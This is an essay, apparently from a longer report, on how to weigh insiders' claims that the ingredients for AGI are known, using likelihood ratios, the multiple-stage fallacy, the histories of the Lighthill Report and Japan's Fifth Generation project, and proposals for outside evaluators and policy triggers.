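The past failures don't give a single probability that the next claim is right, because the result depends on how a forecaster counts them, and the history doesn't show which count is correct. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The claims for search, hand-written knowledge and the perceptron are three trials with no successes, which gives the next claim a 20% chance. Counting the two unsettled cases as failures lowers it to 14%. Leaving those two out and counting Lenat's five sets of predictions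 separately gives 11%.

The cases are also here because they are famous, and claims become famous by being spectacularly right or wrong. Suppose that 100 researchers claimed to know the ingredients and ten were right. If historians remember all ten and only nine of the others, the experts seem to be right about half the time. If they remember one who was right and thirty who were wrong, the experts seem to be right 3% of the time. Nobody has a list of all the claims, including those in forgotten grant applications, so we don't know which distortion is stronger.

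The cases also aren't repeated trials of the same thing, because later speakers learned from earlier ones. Lenat began with what his search programs couldn't do. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* argues from the earlier failures, and Amodei's seven items don't include knowledge that people write down by hand. Someone making a claim in 2025 could learn from seventy years of other people's mistakes, which should make the claim more reliable than Simon's, though nobody can say by how much.

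Finally, every successful search for an invention looks like an unbroken run of failures until it ends. In 1902, no one who had claimed to know how to build a powered aeroplane had yet built one that worked. This was a good reason to examine the Wright brothers' claims closely, but it didn't show that they were wrong.

### Working out the update

A forecaster can do better by asking how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false, which is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company's chief scientist says that the known ingredients are enough for AGI, by a definition the forecaster accepts. Before hearing this, she gave the claim a 30% probability, which is her prior. She thinks insiders in this position would say such a thing 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. These figures are invented to illustrate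 the method.

Imagine 100 companies in this situation. The known ingredients are enough at 30 of them, and 27 of those 30 chief scientists say so. The known ingredients are not enough at the other 70, but 42 of the chief scientists there say they are. Of the 69 chief scientists who make the claim, 27 are right, so hearing it should raise the listener's probability from 30% to 27/69, or 39%.

A claim moves her much further if the speaker stakes something on being right. Suppose people do this for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. She then hears 18 true claims and seven false ones, so her probability should be 72%.

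It is quicker to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The ordinary claim has a ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives 4.5 to 7, or 39%. The costly claim has a ratio of 6, which gives 18 to 7, or 72%. The prior matters as much as the ratio:

| Prior | After the ordinary claim | After the costly claim |
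|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% |
| 60% | 69% | 90% |

The 60% figure for false claims covers honest mistakes as well as salesmanship. Simon and Lenat both believed what they said and were wrong. A listener who is sure that a speaker is honest still has to ask how often honest people in his position are wrong.

By the same figures, an insider's refusal to make the claim can be more informative than the claim. Of the 100 chief scientists, 31 don't make the ordinary claim, and the ingredients are enough at only three of those 31 companies. A listener who expected the claim and didn't hear it should lower their estimate that the ingredients are enough from 30% to about 10%. Pachocki's doubts about 2028 therefore told outsiders more than another optimistic statement from an OpenAI executive would have. Silence is weaker evidence when secrecy could explain it, as at SSI.

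If a second insider from the same laboratory agrees, and the two are independent, the listener can multiply the odds by 1.5 again, which gives 6.75 to 7, or 49%. They are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, what one says doesn't help us guess what the other will say. People who attend the same meetings, see the same results and own the same shares rarely meet that condition. If the second always repeats the first, the listener stays at 39%. A more realistic assumption might be that, once the first has spoken, the second agrees 95% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, which takes the listener to 43%. Treating colleagues as independent quickly becomes absurd, because agreement among ten of them would raise the probability from 30% to 96%.

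Forecasts by people in different organisations can also be correlated if they react to the same news. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) described how forecasts of the time until transformative AI shortened sharply in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year until they were longer than before. A listener who treated each forecast as independent evidence would have changed their own forecast even more than the forecasters did, in both directions.

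### What should move the ratio

For a real claim, the listener has to estimate the two percentages herself. Demonstrated results usually help most, because people who lack an ingredient seldom get the results it would produce. She also has to estimate the ratio of the percentages for the exact claim the speaker made. When Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, o1's results were strong evidence that OpenAI had found a new way to train reasoning, but much weaker evidence that nothing else was missing.

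A dated prediction that others can check also raises the ratio, because a speaker who doubts his own claim has a reason to avoid making one. Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, no other AI company seems to have official AGI timelines. The post makes the forecast more precise and gives reasons to doubt it, which is possible only because Anthropic gave a date and a list of properties. A date raises the ratio less when missing it has no consequences for the speaker, as was the case for Lenat.

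Financial interest lowers the ratio because it gives people a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. If the head of a chip company would announce AGI 95% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1 and the announcement should neither raise nor lower the listener's probability. It is therefore a mistake to treat an executive's enthusiasm as a sign that he is wrong. A statement against the speaker's interest, such as Pachocki's call for voluntary slowdowns, is more informative.

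A speaker's willingness to say what would prove the claim wrong should count for a lot, provided the speaker sticks to it. Lenat's group named tests of its claim in 1985 but lost credit when they lapsed in 1990. Chollet kept his credit by changing his forecast when models passed his test.

A speaker's past predictions also matter, though it is hard to say how much. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects dramatic predictions that seem overconfident from each stage of the career of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous. The essay uses them as evidence about how far people should defer to him. Its author later wrote that a second version should either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. That seems reasonable, because a list of bold errors is good evidence that someone's stated confidence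 is too high, but the listener still has to look at their present argument if it is public.

### The opposite error

A forecaster can also discount too much. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work for no more than a person costs, which they put at $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the ones before it had happened.

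| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
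| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1%, the last five to 38%, and all ten to 0.4%. In Grace's survey of the same year, the median forecast for when a similar standard would be met was 2047.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, had already described how such calculations go wrong. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. After Trump passed the first four, the same figures implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. He won the nomination. Yudkowsky identified three errors that people make when they multiply stages:

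- They don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already succeeded, and how much that would change their minds about the later ones.
- They forget that there may be other routes to the same result.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list produces a smaller answer for almost anything.

The 2023 estimate shows signs of all three. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, largely because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips. But their fifth step already assumed that chip production had grown enormously, which would probably mean many more factories outside Taiwan. When a reader pointed this out, Sanders called it a great criticism and said the figure might be too closely tied to where factories are today.

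A more general difficulty is that later steps have to be judged as if the earlier ones had succeeded. If AI by 2043 has the right algorithms, learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, the optimists of 2023 will have been right three times about things Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted. Someone in that world should trust the optimists much more about robots and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this, and said that their chip forecast would otherwise have been much lower than 46%. It is very hard to know whether they allowed for it enough.

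The list also includes five kinds of bad luck and no good luck. A commenter on the essay proposed three events that might put a slow world back on track:

- an international race to AGI, like the space race
- an expensive early AGI that is good enough at science to make the missing breakthroughs
- an economic boom that pours money into AI

If each event has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 14%, which raises the final estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the estimate rises to about 3%. Sanders replied that including such events was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

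Progress on some steps can also make up for a lack of progress on others. If researchers find much more efficient algorithms, AGI needs fewer chips, and if chips become very cheap, less efficient algorithms will do. A forecast that requires each step to succeed separately leaves out the cases where one goes badly and another goes well enough to compensate.

Small errors at each step also compound quickly. Multiplying the ten figures gives about the same result as ten steps at 58% each. Ten steps at 80% each would give 11%, which is 27 times as high. Few people could say confidently whether a typical step on such a list deserves 58% or 80%.

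The authors have several fair replies. Their definition was very demanding because the contest asked for AI that does nearly all human work cheaply, including physical work. They wrote that they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AI as smart as people, and that they expected AI to become wildly more powerful in any case. Nothing since 2023 has met their definition. They also published every figure, which neither Altman nor Sutskever did, so a critic can replace the ones that look wrong. They pointed out that nobody will know the answer until 2043.

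Multiplying conditional probabilities is also mathematically correct. Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people for later revival, would work. He argued that two examples aren't enough to establish a fallacy. Businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by multiplying the shares that get through each step, and this works much better than guessing the total. That defence is strongest where a business has measured each step many times, but nobody has measured how often a civilisation invents the algorithms for AGI.

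The authors' view that automation takes longer than people expect has held up in part. They gave self-driving cars as one example in the discussion under the essay. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that Waymo was giving about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026. Driving is therefore no longer a good example of something machines can't do, but nearly half of the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California's regulators to intervene.

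The 16% for running costs depended on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Actual AI systems now provide better, though mixed, evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for data on what its test agents cost, and found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable ones was rising exponentially. However, the time horizons METR measures still double about every three months when each agent's spending is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. This is encouraging for software, but it is a long way from cheap AI for nearly all work.

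One of the essay's arguments now counts against its conclusion. Sanders reasoned that well-informed insiders would spend far more if they thought transformative AGI was near. A 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value of doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and the laboratories' spending, hiring and valuations were then far below that scale. By 2026 infrastructure spending had reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the largest laboratories were valued at around a trillion dollars or more. Sarma and colleagues also count capital investment as a forecasting signal, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". The signal is imprecise, because data centres can pay for themselves with AI that falls well short of AGI. But anyone who found Sanders's argument persuasive in 2023 should since have raised their probability that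 transformative AGI is near.

An answer as low as 0.4% also makes it hard to learn from later evidence. A forecaster who starts at 0.4% needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 107 to reach 30%. That would take claims from twelve independent ordinary insiders at 1.5 each, and a single claim with a ratio of 6, from someone who had something to lose by making it, would move her only to 2.4%. Before adopting such a number, she should also estimate the probability without breaking it into steps. If she gets 0.4% one way and 10% the other, she should find out which steps account for the difference before she trusts either figure.

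## What governments have done with such claims, and what they can do

Governments find it harder than forecasters to correct a wrong judgment when better evidence arrives, because they act on claims by hiring people, closing groups and committing budgets for years. Britain sided with the doubters in 1973 and let its main AI laboratory shrink. After siding with the enthusiasts in 1982, Japan spent over $400 million on the ingredients they recommended.

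### Britain, 1973

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It also knew that the researchers at Edinburgh, one of its two main AI groups, were quarrelling. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), the founders disagreed about the nature of the subject. Donald Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to understand the mind.

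The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, for an independent opinion. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council said it wanted an unbiased view from an outsider. Lighthill warned readers that he was only describing how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he had charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

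*Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments on it by four other scientists. He divided AI into three kinds of work:

- automation, such as reading print, translating or working out the structure of molecules
- computer models of the brain and mind
- a "bridge" between them, which mostly meant building robots that imitate people without doing a useful job

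He thought automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though much less than people had hoped, and he was very critical of the robot work. He blamed the disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. Programs had avoided it only when people built in detailed knowledge of one subject, as in Dendral, so he saw little hope for general methods.

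Lighthill was right to be cautious about the field's forecasts. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested checking how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these two, and neither came true.

He was a worse judge of particular techniques. He wrote that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach". Banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He may have meant only that the methods of 1972 could not recognise handwriting, but a council deciding what to fund needed to know whether better methods might come.

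Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty, and had consulted too few AI experts, especially abroad. This was partly unfair, since Lighthill's acknowledgements include Minsky, McCarthy and other Americans. McCarthy's review of the report made a better objection, that Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy considered the main work of the field. This was the study of how problem-solving works in general, whatever the application and whether or not brains do it the same way. Agar also doubts the report's independence. He shows that the council steered it at the start, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

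According to the textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. The effect in America was smaller, and one historian considers 1975 the start of a boom there. By 1973, one of Michie's robots at Edinburgh could pick the parts of a toy out of a heap and assemble them. By 1979, Edinburgh's AI department had four academic staff, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024).

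Lighthill told the council in a 1982 letter that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. The people who remained did important work. David Warren wrote a version of the programming language Prolog that researchers used around the world, and Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctoral thesis under Longuet-Higgins in 1977. But also in 1982, Roger Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

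The council was right that machines would not match people by 2000, but wrong to judge the value of the research on that basis. Keeping a team that understood the subject would have been worth a few dozen salaries.

### Japan, 1982

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned its project much more thoroughly. Its committees held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 to decide what the computers of the 1990s would need. They settled on logical inference as the key ingredient. *Aim of the Project*, a later document from ICOT, the institute that ran the project, described "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of future information processing.

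This was close to Feigenbaum's view that knowledge was the main thing machines lacked, and the planners also called for a new kind of computer to process that knowledge. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows from them. Each application of a rule is one logical inference, like the step from "fever and a stiff neck" to "possible meningitis". Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, describes the target as a prototype with a thousand processors working at once that would perform between 100 million and a billion inferences a second.

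The project ran for eleven years, one more than planned. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. The first stage cost about 8 billion yen, the second 22 billion, the third 21 billion and the extra year 3.6 billion.

Foreign readers expected more than the formal targets. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, told them that the new machines "are going to be intelligent". Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final target.

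The project largely met its formal targets. ICOT built its machines, and Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that several large programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, which was very hard to achieve at the time. One of them, a theorem prover, settled some open problems in algebra. But Shapiro (1992), who had believed in the approach from the start, conceded that ICOT had shown logic programming to be practical, though not that it was better than the alternatives. A committee that MITI set up found the results too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone.

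Ordinary computers had also caught up. By the figures in Kahaner's summary, each processor in the final machine performed roughly 200,000 inferences a second, and the whole machine about 200 million, which was within the target range. In 1993 ICOT's own software ran the same language on a commercial DEC computer at 3.7 million inferences a second. The tests may not have been identical, but the commercial processor was about 18 times as fast as one of the special ones.

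The planners were also wrong about what logic programming would be good for. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, ICOT's director, Fuchi (1987), thought it was "extremely well suited to natural language processing" and expected it to support translation. Machines instead learned to translate well from examples, using neural networks.

One outside assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames the plan, because nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* replies in effect that the staff planned each stage only at the end of the previous one, with budgets that depended on results. Both are probably right. The staff could change the details every few years, and they changed the core language when Prolog proved awkward for parallel work, but they never had to test logic programming against a rival method.

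### The answers to Japan

The United States responded before Japan had built anything. Companies formed the consortium where Lenat started Cyc, and the Defense Department began Strategic Computing, which Issues in Science and Technology describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme. It aimed to build an electronic assistant for pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robot vehicles for the Army. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a Times Higher Education review of a history of the programme, concludes that it failed overall. Gwern thinks the managers had little to do with the failure, because expert systems and robot vehicles were hard and needed computing power that did not yet exist.

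Britain responded with the Alvey programme of 1983, which cost about £350 million, about £200 million of it from the government. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. According to Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*, a committee was asking for another $1.5 billion before the programme ended.

The American and British governments treated Japan's commitment as a reason to believe in the technology. But MITI's planners had no evidence beyond the published research that everyone else had read, and Howe says that Edinburgh's Prolog had strongly influenced them. So Britain cut funding for AI research in 1973, and ten years later paid to rebuild it in response to a foreign project that was partly based on work by researchers who had survived the cut. The fear of losing a large industry was a separate and more reasonable motive, but it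 justified only spending that would have protected the industry, and a robot vehicle for the Army would not have.

### Whether to use a probability at all

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on this kind of forecast. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about human extinction, but most of it applies to AGI dates too. They distinguish three ways of estimating a probability. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, and an engineer can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory. Where there are no similar cases and no theory, people can only use their judgement, and a number makes that judgement look more exact than it is. Nobody can check forecasts of such rare events well enough to find out who is good at them. Narayanan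 and Kapoor therefore advise governments to choose policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates.

The surveys support much of this, since a government can't plan around a forecast that doubles when the format of the question changes. Sarma and colleagues' case is weaker for AGI than for extinction, because some steps towards AGI have happened in public and forecasters can be scored on them. They also point out that some inputs, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value.

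A government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to act. Sarma and colleagues note that military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Waiting is the right choice only if the danger is unlikely enough or the precaution expensive enough.

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost at a cost *C*, and frost would otherwise destroy fruit worth *L*. If the chance of frost is *p*, protection saves *pL* on average, so it is worth buying when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. The last section's example was a forecaster who raised her probability from 30% to 39% after hearing an insider's claim. The rule tells her government whether that matters, on any scale of costs:

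| Cost of acting | Loss avoided | Act if the probability exceeds | At 30% | At 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | Act | Act |
| 7 | 20 | 35% | Wait | Act |
| 12 | 20 | 60% | Wait | Wait |

Cheap precautions, such as hiring a few specialists, belong in the top row. Only someone who puts the chance below 5% should wait, so nobody needs to settle how far to discount the insider. Very expensive measures, such as halting all large training runs, might belong in the bottom row, where the claim doesn't change the decision either. The claim matters only for measures between these two.

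The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the value of checking a claim. Suppose there are 100 cases like the one in the middle row, and the claim is true in 30 of them. Without a check, the best policy is always to wait, which loses 20 in each of the 30 true cases, an average of 6 per case. Now suppose an outside evaluator confirms 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The government acts on the 25 confirmed claims at a cost of 7 each, or 175, and loses 240 in the 12 true cases the evaluator missed. The average falls to 4.15 per case, so the check is worth up to 1.85 per case, more than a quarter of the cost of acting.

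In the top row, the check has no value. Acting in every case costs 1, while relying on the evaluator would cost 2.65, mostly because of the 12 missed cases. Demanding better evidence before taking a cheap precaution can therefore be a mistake, even if the evidence is good.

The rule is easy to misapply in two ways. First, it holds only if the action would prevent the loss, a condition Strategic Computing failed to meet. Second, if the loss is as large as human extinction, the threshold falls almost to zero, so even a tiny, unverifiable probability seems to justify any action. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is strongest in this second case. A drastic measure may also have a small chance of causing a disaster, perhaps by concentrating power in a few hands, and a government that counts tiny probabilities of the harm it wants to prevent has to count those of the harm it might cause.

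### Planning by triggers

Sarma and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that governments should not plan around a single date. They recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios, especially plausible and damaging ones that nobody has prepared for. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official learns little from a 20% chance of some event unless the forecaster also says how a particular decision would change that chance.

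Their other main proposal is to decide in advance which observations should prompt a change of plan, with different evidence for different policies. Safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether those abilities change, for example, the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs. Investment in research should continue regardless of forecasts. The response to December's cryptographic findings fits this advice, since agencies told operators to move to newer encryption without needing to settle when AGI will arrive.

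Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that should make governments rethink plans that assume AGI is a long way off. Both may be close. The first is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate will grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, around May 2027. But Sarma and colleagues don't say what success rate they have in mind.

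The second trigger is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. OpenAI has passed it if the measure is hours worked, because its agents already do about three-quarters of them, but probably not if the measure is who does the difficult part. A government that adopted this trigger without choosing a measure would end up arguing about definitions when it was supposed to act.

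OpenAI supplied the figures itself, and Sarma and colleagues recognize the problem with self-reporting. They think the laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research, but expect each to hesitate to share its numbers if others don't, for fear of competitors and regulators. They therefore suggest that companies agree on common measures, with government help if necessary. They also want long-term public funding for outside evaluators to test what the systems can do. These evaluators would keep some questions secret and write new ones often, since leading benchmarks tend to saturate within two years.

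They also say that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report is an odd case by that standard, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its prose, though people directed and checked the work.

Independence also isn't enough. Lighthill had no stake in AI, but he had only two months and no experience in the field. Shapiro knew logic programming well and had hoped it would win, so his admission that it hadn't is more convincing. An evaluator needs to know the field as well as Shapiro did, have no commitment to a particular approach, and have more than two months.

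### Checking insiders from 2026

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the six companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

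Such auditors could make insiders' claims easier to check, because they would see records that outsiders can't. But an audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures, not whether it knows how to build AGI. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. SSI is not one of the six companies, so the accord provides no way to examine Sutskever's idea.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law for the leading laboratories that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor,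 and Amodei runs one of the largest AI companies.

That is a good reason for others to write the law, and to exempt companies too small to train the most powerful models. It is a weaker objection to the evaluators, because a company that lets outsiders read its internal results gives up some of its secrecy. A more likely problem is that evaluators who work beside a laboratory's staff for years, and depend on them for access, come to share their views. American regulators face the same risk with the examiners they station in the largest banks. The government could reduce it by paying the evaluators itself, moving them between companies every year or two and publishing their main findings. This would also satisfy Sarma and colleagues, who care more about who runs an evaluation than where the evaluators work.

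Evaluators with that access could check several claims that outsiders have been unable to settle. They could choose the tasks for OpenAI's planned automated researcher and count how many it finished without help. They could also test whether an unreleased Anthropic model has the four properties of "powerful AI".

Altman's claim to know how to build AGI is harder to check. But an evaluator could ask a company making such a claim to list, in confidence, every method it thinks necessary, and could later report whether the finished system used anything else. If OpenAI had given an evaluator that list in January 2025, outsiders could now find out whether Astra needed an idea that wasn't on it.
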